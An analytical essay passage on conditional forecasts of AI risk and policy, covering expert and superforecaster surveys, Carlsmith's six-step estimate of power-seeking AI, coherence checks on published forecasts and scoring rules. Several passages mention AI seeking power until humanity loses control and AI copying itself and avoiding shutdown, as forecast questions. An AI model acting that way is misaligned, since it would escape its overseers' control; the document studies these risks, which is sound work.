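The superforecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, learned most from questions about concrete harms. The experts, who averaged 17%, learned most from questions about whether researchers had succeeded in making AI safe. The superforecasters rated 13 interview-based questions, and nine of these were more informative than any of the ten popular questions that the researchers took from forecasting platforms. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average.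 This is a low bar, because the platforms weren't trying to write informative questions.

The averages depend heavily on individuals. One superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut large numbers of people out of basic services, but said that if that happened, his probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum for him, and his answer was the main reason it came second overall. No difference between two questions within either group was statistically significant. The one-minute round was a poor filter for experts because the researchers had colleagues stand in for them. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the researchers picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

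McCaslin and colleagues note that nobody knows whether forecasts for 2050 or later are accurate, or whether conditional forecasts are accurate over any time horizon. All the worried participants were experts and all the sceptical ones were superforecasters, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of opinion. It also took a lot of labour to produce a handful of useful questions.

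### A catastrophe and a failed response

The superforecasters' top question is the study's closest match to an if-then forecast about policy. It resolves "yes" only if, by 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people within a year without anyone in control of them intending it, and the world then fails to respond adequately. A panel of experts would judge the response two years later and call it inadequate if it had cut the chance of a similar disaster over the next three years by less than 10%. The superforecasters gave a "yes" about a 6% chance, and assuming one multiplied their probability of extinction by 23 on average.

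That 6% is the joint probability of a threshold event and the absence of an effective response, and nobody estimated the two parts separately. A forecaster could reach 6% by giving a catastrophe a 12% chance and expecting the response to fail half the time, or by giving it a 60% chance and expecting the response to fail one time in ten. An official who wants to know how governments would react can't tell which of these a forecaster expects. It is also impossible to tell how much of the 23-fold increase comes from the deaths and how much from the failure to respond.

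The Institute later posted the question on Manifold, a prediction market, with a title about whether the response will be insufficient *if* AI kills more than a million people. A trader who relies on the title would answer 50% in the first case and 10% in the second, but under the survey's wording the answer would be 6% in both. A clearer tree would have separate nodes for the catastrophe and the response, and would include the probability of extinction after a good response as well as after a bad one.

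### Questions that divide people

The Institute ran another study in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree so much about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration because opponents worked together. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing questions that would be settled by about 2030. Their final question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

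A question can inform both sides without bringing them closer, so the researchers also calculated its value of discrimination, which is the current disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. The two experts who agreed about Congress but gave a declaration chances of 10% and 80% put the law at 14% and 42%. Once they know whether there was a declaration, they will both say 50% or both say 10%, so the declaration is a perfect convergent question for them. If one of them instead thought that a declaration would reassure Congress that companies were policing themselves, the answer could leave the two further apart.

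The debates changed neither side's forecasts much. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. One of the best questions for bringing the two sides closer was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points on average.

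One of the main sources of disagreement was how well society would respond to dangerous AI. Six worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. They had in effect learned the answer to an if-then question about how politicians would respond to a striking new model.

### Can a warning raise the risk in one study and lower it in another?

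In the tree study, the worried experts' probability of extinction rose 1.9-fold on average if AI shut many people out of basic services by 2030. A reader found this odd, since a warning shot might frighten governments into action and so reduce the danger. The researchers replied that the worried group in the adversarial collaboration, which included many similar people, would have lowered its estimate after a series of escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. The main reason was that the group expected a stronger response.

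The first possible explanation is chance, because only five experts answered the question in the tree study. One of them tripled his estimate, but the other four still averaged about a 1.6-fold increase, so he isn't the only reason the average rose. Four people are too few, though, to show what worried experts in general think.

The events were also very different. Frozen bank accounts might persist for years without a political crisis, while mass deaths would be hard to ignore. An expert can coherently hold both views. Suppose she puts the probability of extinction at 17%, but after a warning shot would put it at 8% if governments responded well and 40% if they didn't. Whether the warning shot raises or lowers her overall estimate then depends on a single if-then forecast, the probability that governments would respond well if one occurred.

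| Chance of a good response to the warning | Probability of extinction after the warning |
|---|---|
| 40% | 27% |
| 72% | 17% |
| 90% | 11% |

If she thinks governments have a 40% chance of responding well to locked accounts and a 90% chance of responding well to mass deaths, the first warning raises her estimate and the second lowers it. The remark is therefore not evidence of incoherence, but it suggests that "a warning shot" is too broad a condition for a survey. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask the same experts how likely a good response is after each event.

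### Branches that nobody drew

People tend to forget what a tree leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car won't start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the whole diagram put 8% of failures in the last branch. Removing three named branches should have increased that share to 47%, but people who saw the shortened diagram put only 14% there. Professional mechanics also gave the last branch far too little.

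A tree of routes to a licensing law could have the same problem. If it shows only a declaration and a catastrophe, experts will probably underestimate the chance of a law that follows an election or a scandal over children's safety. The interviews in the tree study seem prone to this problem because they usually followed one path of rising danger, and the researchers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events.

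Drawing more branches creates the opposite problem, because splitting an event into cases can raise its judged probability. In the support theory that Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, people judge a probability by weighing the evidence that comes to mind for a description against the evidence for its alternative. If "a law" brings to mind two units of support and "no law" brings six, the judged probability is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Splitting the law into "a law after a declaration, after a catastrophe or after an election" might raise its support to four and the probability to 40%, although the event is the same. In one of their experiments, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. Others, who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave shares that added up to 73%.

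In a follow-up survey for the tree study, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 possible combinations of answers to four of the best questions, from none coming true to all four. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the researchers showed each person the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied. Two of the seven had raised that probability about fourfold since the first survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that events since the summer of 2023 or the exercise itself might be responsible. The increases may be an example of support theory, which would predict higher estimates after an exercise that spelled out so many ways for things to go wrong, but the other five forecasters didn't change theirs at all. The method also quickly becomes impractical as questions are added, since ten yes-or-no questions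 would have 1,024 combinations.

### Long chains

Another kind of tree has a single branch, and the outcome occurs only if every step along it happens. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first published in 2021, is the best-known example about AI. It estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

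| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically with advanced skills | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

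The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments of this kind that make a conclusion look unlikely merely by dividing it into many steps. His example was a 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each about 50%, and arrived at 2%, though Trump won the nomination the next year.

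Yudkowsky blames several habits for making the final probability too low. People dislike giving probabilities near 100%, and the error compounds with each step. Someone who believes that each of six steps is 95% likely should give the whole chain 74%, but if she writes 85% each time, the product is 38%. People also don't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the House and the Senate each have a 30% chance of passing a licensing bill, but the Senate's chance is 80% once the House has passed it. The correct product is 24%, but someone who uses 30% for both gets 9%. Finally, people overlook other routes to the same outcome, which is the problem of missing branches again.

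One reply is that the product rule requires multiplying, so the fault must lie in the numbers being multiplied. A chain also doesn't force anyone to a low answer. When Carlsmith's reviewers put their own probabilities on his steps, some reached products far below 1% and one reached more than 75%. Chains also correct for an opposite error, since people asked directly about a joint event usually give too high a probability. I don't see a general reason to trust either the product or the direct answer more.

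 Asking for both and showing the expert the gap costs little, and so does asking how each step might fail.

### What did the LEAP panelists predict?

In November 2025 the Institute reported that the average expert on the LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress, not how likely each scenario was. This lets the Institute reward accurate answers, because a later vote of the panel can settle the question and no single measurement could.

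*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* started a dispute about these figures. It objected that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, leaving no option for people who expected less. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower futures too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The critic also worried that the options might pull people's estimates upwards, and cited an earlier Institute survey on human extinction by 2100 as evidence that wording can matter enormously. The median answer in that survey was 5% when people gave percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds alongside examples of other rare events. The report's author saw this as a special problem with very small probabilities, and said the Institute was testing the effects of wording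 within LEAP.

The later complaint, about probabilities, was more damaging. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure of it both answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. The report's author at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, with "best matching" added. After another forum user, titotal, took up the argument, the Institute changed the text. By 2 December it said that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

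The original wording had some basis, because a scenario's expected share of the vote is also the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose it. But that can differ greatly from the probability that most of the panel, or the largest group, will choose it, and anyone who combines the scenarios with if-then forecasts needs to know which probability they have. Suppose an expert expects the panel to split 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid, and is 90% sure that "moderate" will get the most votes. She gives a licensing law a 10% chance under slow progress, 20% under moderate and 60% under rapid.

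| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Implied chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her chance of a law in each scenario | 10% | 20% | 60% | |
| Weights from expected votes | 28% | 49% | 23% | 26% |
| Weights from the chance of getting the most votes | 5% | 90% | 5% | 22% |

If she also said directly that the law had a 22% chance, an analyst using the vote shares would wrongly conclude that she had contradicted herself.

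## Do published forecasts of AI policy responses fit together?

No published study asked for every answer in the running example, but several asked for enough of them to test at least one coherence rule. The researchers ran few such checks themselves, so the calculations below are new and use their published figures, except where the text credits the researchers. Because most of the figures are medians, an apparent violation is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

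### A catastrophe and a limit on computing power

Participants in the 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute gave a 30% chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. The comparison figure was 10%, which could be either the chance if no catastrophe happens or the overall chance. Aldred also reports a 15% chance of "compute capacity restrictions" by 2027. If both questions were about the same kind of limit, the deadline rule caps the chance of limits by 2025 at 15%. This also caps the chance the participants could consistently have given to a catastrophe by 2025, which Aldred does not report. That second cap depends on what the 10% means. In the table, *c* is the chance of a catastrophe by 2025.

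| Meaning of the 10% | Condition for coherence | Highest possible *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of limits if there is no catastrophe | 0.3 × *c* + 0.1 × (1 − *c*) ≤ 0.15 | 25% |
| Overall chance of limits | 0.3 × *c* ≤ 0.10 | 33% |

The second row holds because a catastrophe followed by limits can't be more likely than limits.

The participants also gave a moderate catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant from mid-2023 to the end of 2030, the chance by the end of 2025 would be about 42%, above both caps. On the first reading, limits by 2025 would then have an 18% chance, more than the 15% for 2027.

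The forecasts fit only if the participants expected most of the danger to come later. Someone who gave a catastrophe a 25% chance by the end of 2025 would have to give it a 73% chance over the next five years if it hadn't happened by then. That view is plausible for people who expected AI to become much more capable. But their definition of a moderate catastrophe required only a disaster and a worried statement from a senior official, so it's less obvious why one should have been unlikely in the early years. The mismatch may also have arisen because only five or six people answered each question on average, or because "compute capacity" meant something other than the size of training runs.

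Two other forecasts from the workshop are harder to reconcile. Participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on whether the US restricted compute. The overall chance must lie between those figures, so more than ten is the likelier result. But their median estimate of the number at the forefront of transformative AI (AI as consequential as the industrial revolution) was four, and the upper quartile was seven. Both forecasts could be right if the field shrinks sharply before transformative AI arrives, or if the two questions defined the forefront differently. An official who wants to know how many companies a law would have to cover could find support in the same report for either about four or more than ten.

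### Figures that could hardly disagree

The workshop's forecasts about self-improving AI fit together much better. Participants considered software built around language models, such as Auto-GPT, that might repeatedly improve its own code. One possible policy would stop models from calling themselves through an API, the interface that lets programs use a model. Another, which the workshop called export controls, would make it illegal for anyone in the US to publish a model above a stated capability level.

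| Policy by 2027 | Chance of policy | Self-improvement with it | Self-improvement without it | Implied overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | 67% | 90% | 88.4% |
| API restrictions and export controls | 5% | 60% | 90% | 88.5% |

The total probability rule requires the two rows to imply the same overall chance of self-improvement, and they do, to a tenth of a percentage point.

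The agreement between the rows is weak evidence of coherence, because the policies are so unlikely that forecasts assuming a policy barely affect the total. If the participants had put those forecasts at 0% instead of 60%, the second row would have come to 85.5%, and if they had said 100%, it would have come to 90.5%. The rows agree mainly because the participants gave 90% both times.

A stricter test looks only at futures with API restrictions. Out of 100 futures, 7 have them, and 5 of those 7 also have export controls. If self-improvement has a 67% chance given API restrictions, it happens in about 4.7 of the 7. At most 2 of those 4.7 can be futures without export controls, so self-improvement must happen in at least 2.7 of the 5 futures with both policies, which is 54%. The published forecast for those futures is 60%, so it passes, though a forecast of 50% would have failed.

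If self-improvement happens in 3 of the 5 futures with both policies, the same count implies that it happens in about 1.7 of the 2 with API restrictions alone, or roughly 85%, a figure the report doesn't give. On these figures, API restrictions without export controls would lower the chance of self-improvement only from 90% to about 85%, and the 67% mostly reflects futures that have both policies. But with percentages this small, rounding matters a lot. If the unrounded chances of the policies were 7.4% and 4.6%, the 85% would be 79%, and if they were 6.5% and 5.5%, it would be above 100%, which is impossible.

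### Eleven people and a government project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* shows individual answers more clearly. This 2025 report is based on a three-hour online workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, using the IDEA protocol. Participants assumed that the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold would be developed in the US by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. For a project to count, the government would have to decide when training starts and stops and obtain the finished model.

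The average answer was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. Participants also divided such a project into five routes that don't overlap.

| Route | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several labs in a consortium | 14% |
| One private company works under contract | 9% |
| A government lab does the work | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
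| The government legally compels a company | 3% |
| Total | 34% |

The IAPS researchers checked whether each participant's five routes added up to their overall forecast. The sums matched exactly for seven of the eleven participants, were off by one percentage point for three, and were off by eight for one. Because the researchers averaged the forecasts instead of taking medians, coherent individual forecasts would have produced a coherent total. But the match between the two 34% figures is weak evidence that individuals were coherent, since the four discrepancies together could shift the average by at most one point (11 ÷ 11). The individual sums are better evidence of coherence, though the participants may well have done the addition themselves, because they had all the definitions in front of them and could revise their answers.

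The average forecast that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there was one, was 46%. Multiplying this by the 34% average forecast that there would be such a project gives a joint probability of about 16%. Policy experts gave higher answers to both questions, so multiplying the overall averages could have given a misleading result, but calculating the joint probability separately for the two types of participant and then averaging also gives about 16%. That figure assumes that the system is first developed in the US by 2035. For someone who gives that a 50% chance, the joint probability would be about 8%.

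Several participants at first didn't realise that the question about military control assumed a government-led project, so the researchers treated their early answers as invalid. This happened in a small group that included professional forecasters, who had received written definitions in advance. An emailed survey would probably not have caught the mistake.

Five workshop participants wrote that the government would be more likely to compel a company if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Nobody put a number on this, but the average forecast of 3% for compulsion limits what that number could coherently be. If an adversary's breakthrough has a 20% chance, the chance of compulsion after one can't exceed 15% (3% ÷ 20%), and if it has a 50% chance, the limit is 6%. To be coherent, participants who thought compulsion a likely response to a Chinese breakthrough must have either thought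 such a breakthrough very unlikely before the American system arrives or put the chance of compulsion much higher than the average.

### Scenarios and the overall forecast

The largest test of whether experts' scenario forecasts match their overall forecasts is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave overall forecasts and separate forecasts for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated the chance that a panel of experts would choose each scenario most often, which avoids the confusion between vote shares and probabilities that affected the LEAP survey.

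On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The table uses these probabilities to weight their median forecasts.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Implied by scenarios | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
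| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

The forecasts for GDP growth and the labour share fit together almost perfectly. In the other rows, the overall forecast is closer to the slow scenario than the weights imply. Economists may have thought less about AI when they gave their overall forecasts than when a question described it in detail.

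Another explanation is that respondents gave medians, which don't average the way means do. If rapid progress would make AI use very high, that possibility raises the overall mean more than the overall median, so an overall forecast of 10.1% for assisted work hours can be coherent. This doesn't explain the unemployment row, because someone with exactly those scenario forecasts should think unemployment more likely than not to exceed 5%. But the row combines different people's medians, and many respondents probably rounded to whole numbers.

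Karger and colleagues also tested individual answers. One check compared each overall forecast with the one implied by the respondent's scenario forecasts, but it was lenient. As printed, the formula would flag a respondent who forecast 2.5% growth overall only if her scenario forecasts implied more than 15% growth or a fall of more than 10%. A stricter check required the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. The researchers asked experts and superforecasters who failed a check to reconsider, then excluded answers that still failed the stricter one.

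| Group | Respondents before checks on GDP | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 7% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 8% |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 35% |

The public's rate isn't comparable with the others, because the researchers didn't invite members of the public to correct their answers. The expert rates are notable because the experts were paid by the hour for a survey that took eight hours on average, and they had a chance to correct their answers. Some still gave an overall forecast outside the range of their own scenarios, though they may not have opened the email inviting corrections. The exclusions changed the group medians only slightly, with the economists' forecast of growth under rapid progress falling from 3.5% to 3.3%.

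There was more incoherence in how uncertain people said they were. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 5% growth if it happens, but expects 2.5% growth overall. In the other 70% of futures, growth must average about 1.4%. The gap between 5% and 1.4% alone gives her overall forecast a standard deviation of at least 1.6 points. If she says there is an 80% chance that growth will be between 1.2% and 3.8%, her standard deviation is only about 1 point, and no forecast for the remaining futures can make her answers consistent. Karger and colleagues fitted curves to each person's answers and found that 11% to 21% of the economists' sets of answers were incoherent in this way, depending on the question. They note that the choice of curve might explain some cases.

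The survey also covered six policies, including a universal basic income and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on AI. The economists' median forecasts of the chance that the US would adopt each policy by the end of 2026 ranged from under 1% to 15%. Many respondents wrote that rapid progress would make adoption more likely in the long run, and some thought a basic income would become inevitable. But the researchers asked only what effects each policy would have under rapid progress, not how likely the US would be to adopt it, so, as in the IAPS workshop, the if-then forecasts were made in words, without probabilities.

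### Will governments wait for a disaster?

The ninth wave of the LEAP survey (19 May to 10 June 2026) asked for probabilities of both a threshold event and a policy response. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the threshold event is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050. If it happens, they gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

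The policy response is a decision by the US, the UK or the EU to restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, which satisfies the deadline rule.

Nobody was asked how likely a restriction would be if a disaster came first, but the separate forecasts for the two events limit the possible answers. Out of 100 futures, 50 have a restriction by 2030, and about 16 have a disaster by 2031 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Even if all 16 of those also had a restriction, the other 34 restrictions would come without a disaster. So at least two-thirds of restrictions by 2030 would happen without one, and the chance of a restriction by 2030 if there is no disaster by 2031 must be at least 41%.

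Together, the median forecasts are therefore inconsistent with governments acting only after a disaster. But they are consistent with any probability, from 0% to 100%, of a restriction after a disaster, so an agency preparing for one can't use them to predict whether a restriction would follow. Forecasters would also have needed to estimate how likely a restriction would be if a disaster happened.

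The forecasters' written reasons help explain why a restriction without a disaster seemed likely. Those who expected a restriction early regarded Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also expected the EU to use enforcement powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a restriction late argued that governments don't need to restrict models that companies voluntarily hold back. Anthropic's decision thus supports opposite if-then forecasts, because it makes regulation more likely as evidence of danger and less likely as a substitute for regulation.

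The survey also asked how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity under different scenarios. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100. The Institute's summary omits the forecast for the moderate scenario and the overall probability, so readers can't use it to check these forecasts against the total probability rule. Coherence also requires the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause to be at least as high as the chance of one from AI alone. The forecasts for 2100 under rapid progress meet this requirement, since the median expert gave 15% for any cause and 10% for AI.

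### Safeguards that nobody forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closest to an if-then forecast that has already been put to use. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, and 1.5% if, in the first three months of 2026, AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

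By the total probability rule, 0.3% must be at least 1.5% multiplied by the chance that AI would match the virologists by then. That chance can't have exceeded 20%, and it would have to be lower if any risk remained without the capability. If that remaining risk were 0.2%, for example, the chance would be about 8%. The experts seem to have met this condition easily, because most of them didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030.

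However, models had crossed the threshold by April 2025. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested virologists and models and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team. An expert who learned only this should have raised her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. She might instead conclude that the test was a poorer sign of danger than she had thought, since models had passed it without the rest of the world looking as she had imagined. That would be reasonable, but it would mean giving up the 1.5% forecast just when it was supposed to become useful. A planner should ask whether she would raise her estimate or discount the test, especially since people respond differently to supposing a fact and to learning it.

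*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also reports how safeguards changed the forecasts. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, experts put the risk at 1.25% before safeguards were mentioned and at 0.4% if AI companies and governments adopted them. The safeguards were tighter protection of AI models against misuse and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The abstract is easy to misread because it gives the 0.4% after the rise to 1.5%, which comes from a different scenario.

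If the 1.25% allowed for some chance that these safeguards would exist, the risk without them must be higher than 1.25%. How much higher depends on the chance of safeguards in that scenario.

| Chance of safeguards if AI has the capability | Implied risk without safeguards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 4.7% |

Suppose one expert is confident that governments would respond and another expects them to do nothing. Both could put the risk at 1.25% once AI has the capability and at 0.4% if safeguards are also adopted, yet their estimates of the risk without safeguards could differ by a factor of more than three. Identifying this disagreement requires another if-then forecast, the chance that governments and companies adopt the safeguards once AI has the capability. That forecast would be unnecessary if respondents were told to assume no safeguards when they gave the 1.25%,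 but the published summaries don't make clear whether they were.

### Conditions that have come true

Some of these questions have begun to meet events. The table compares forecasts from the studies with what had happened by December 2026.

| Event | Forecast | Closest thing to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on the laboratory test | Most respondents: after 2030 | OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025 |
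| The US requires developers to report large training runs | 15% by 2026 | A presidential order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Three of the largest AI labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment | 50% before 2027 | Joint commitments in May 2024; White House accord in September 2026 |
| A moderate AI catastrophe | 80% by 2030 | The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 |
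| The US, UK or EU restricts the first release of a model on safety grounds | 25% by 2028 | A US export directive in June 2026 |

Only the virology result is clear, because the question specified a test and a standard. All the others depend on wording.

The reporting question from the 2023 workshop was arguably settled within six months, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models above a stated size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A judge who asks whether the US required reporting at any time up to the deadline would probably answer yes, while one who asks whether the requirement was in force at the deadline would answer no. The participants' 15% forecast looks bad on the first reading and good on the second.

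The question about a joint commitment is even less settled, because nobody defined what it means to constrain development. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 also leaves companies a lot of freedom. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all of which a company can adopt without slowing down or holding anything back. Yet a forecaster who gave 50% in 2023 probably imagined something much like a public agreement between the heads of the main companies.

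The workshop's definition of a moderate catastrophe was so loose that people could reasonably disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face, a break-in at one company, was a disaster. Under that definition, a cabinet member's criticism would count if the incident "triggered" it, but a senator's would not. The attack falls far short of LEAP's definition of a major harm event, since no one has reported deaths or damage on that scale. An analyst who read the workshop's 30% as the chance of compute limits after "an AI catastrophe" would have to decide which definition the attack had met, and the workshop's forecast had already expired by then.

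The export directive came closest to counting. On 12 June 2026, two days after the ninth LEAP survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Institute decided that this didn't count because the question was about a first release, and Anthropic had already released the models. That follows the wording, but it left the question open even though a government had cut off access to a leading model. The median expert had given a yes answer a 25% chance by 2028. If the question had been about restricting access to a model, the answer would have been yes almost immediately.

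The directive also differs from the export control that the 2023 workshop considered, which would have stopped Americans from publishing powerful models. The two studies used similar terms for different actions. But the directive fits the pattern implied by the LEAP medians, in which governments act before any major disaster.

Forecasts about US law can be unclear about whether state laws count. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It doesn't count in the running example, whose full wording requires a federal statute and a permit, but people could disagree about whether it counts if a survey question specified only "a binding US law on frontier AI".

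OpenAI's declaration about Astra in September 2026 was also a threshold event, but none of the studies here had asked beforehand how likely a policy response to one was. There is therefore no earlier forecast to compare with the accord that followed four weeks later, and the timing alone does not show that the declaration led to the accord.

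## How are if-then forecasts scored?

If a panel had estimated in 2025 how likely a government response was after a declaration like OpenAI's, we could now compare its estimates with events. Forecasting platforms make such comparisons with formulas called scoring rules. The choice of formula also affects the forecasts themselves, because forecasters who want a good score will report whatever numbers they expect to score best.

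Scoring a forecaster by the probability she put on whatever happened rewards her for exaggerating her confidence. The expert in the running example thinks a declaration has a 0.4 chance. If she reports 0.4, she can expect 0.52 points (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). If she reports 0, as though she were sure that no declaration will come, she can expect 0.6. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a die, where someone who believes the chance of a six is 17% would do better to say 5%.

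Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The two most common proper rules are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the same squared penalty on which the expert did worse than her coherent rival, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is never above 0, and higher is better.

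| Report for A (true belief 0.4) | Expected points, tempting formula | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Minus infinity |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.75 |

The two proper scoring rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that fails to happen raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. The log score therefore distinguishes much better between forecasters who disagree about rare events, but one bad miss can outweigh a long run of good forecasts. Metaculus, which bases all its scores on the logarithm, limits this effect by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

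### Grading the branch that happened

Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs, which ask for one forecast if a condition is met and another if it isn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true and ignores the other, like a bet that is called off when its condition fails. In its example, the community gave Alphabet's market value a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing falls short, Metaculus grades the 44% like any other forecast and ignores the 56%.

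The expert gives the law a probability of 0.5 after a declaration and 0.1 without one, which would produce the following log scores.

| What happens | Forecast graded | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration and law | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Declaration, no law | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| No declaration, law | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| No declaration, no law | 0.9 (1 − 0.1) | −0.11 |

She still does best by reporting honestly. Her expected score for the pair is P(A) times her expected score if there is a declaration, plus P(not A) times her expected score if there isn't. The number she reports for "if there is a declaration" affects only the first part. Multiplying that part by P(A), which is 0.4, doesn't change which report gives the highest expected score. Under a proper rule, that report is 0.5, her true P(B given A).

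The multiplication does weaken her reason to think hard. If she carelessly reported 0.3 instead of 0.5, she would expect to lose 0.087 points in futures with a declaration, or 0.035 points averaged over all futures. If a declaration had only a 1% chance, her average loss would be less than a thousandth of a point.

The proof also assumes that her report can't change P(A). Suppose a developer that wants to avoid a licensing law reads her forecast before deciding whether to make a declaration. If she honestly says 0.5, the chance of a declaration stays at 0.4, and she expects to score −0.47. If she says 0.8, the developer becomes more reluctant, the chance drops to 0.1, and she expects −0.38. The false report scores better because the law is easier to predict when there is no declaration, and her report makes a declaration less likely. Few forecasters have that much influence, though some employees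 of AI companies might. Grading her against other forecasters on the same branch, as Metaculus' Peer score does, would remove this gain, since everyone benefits equally from the easier question.

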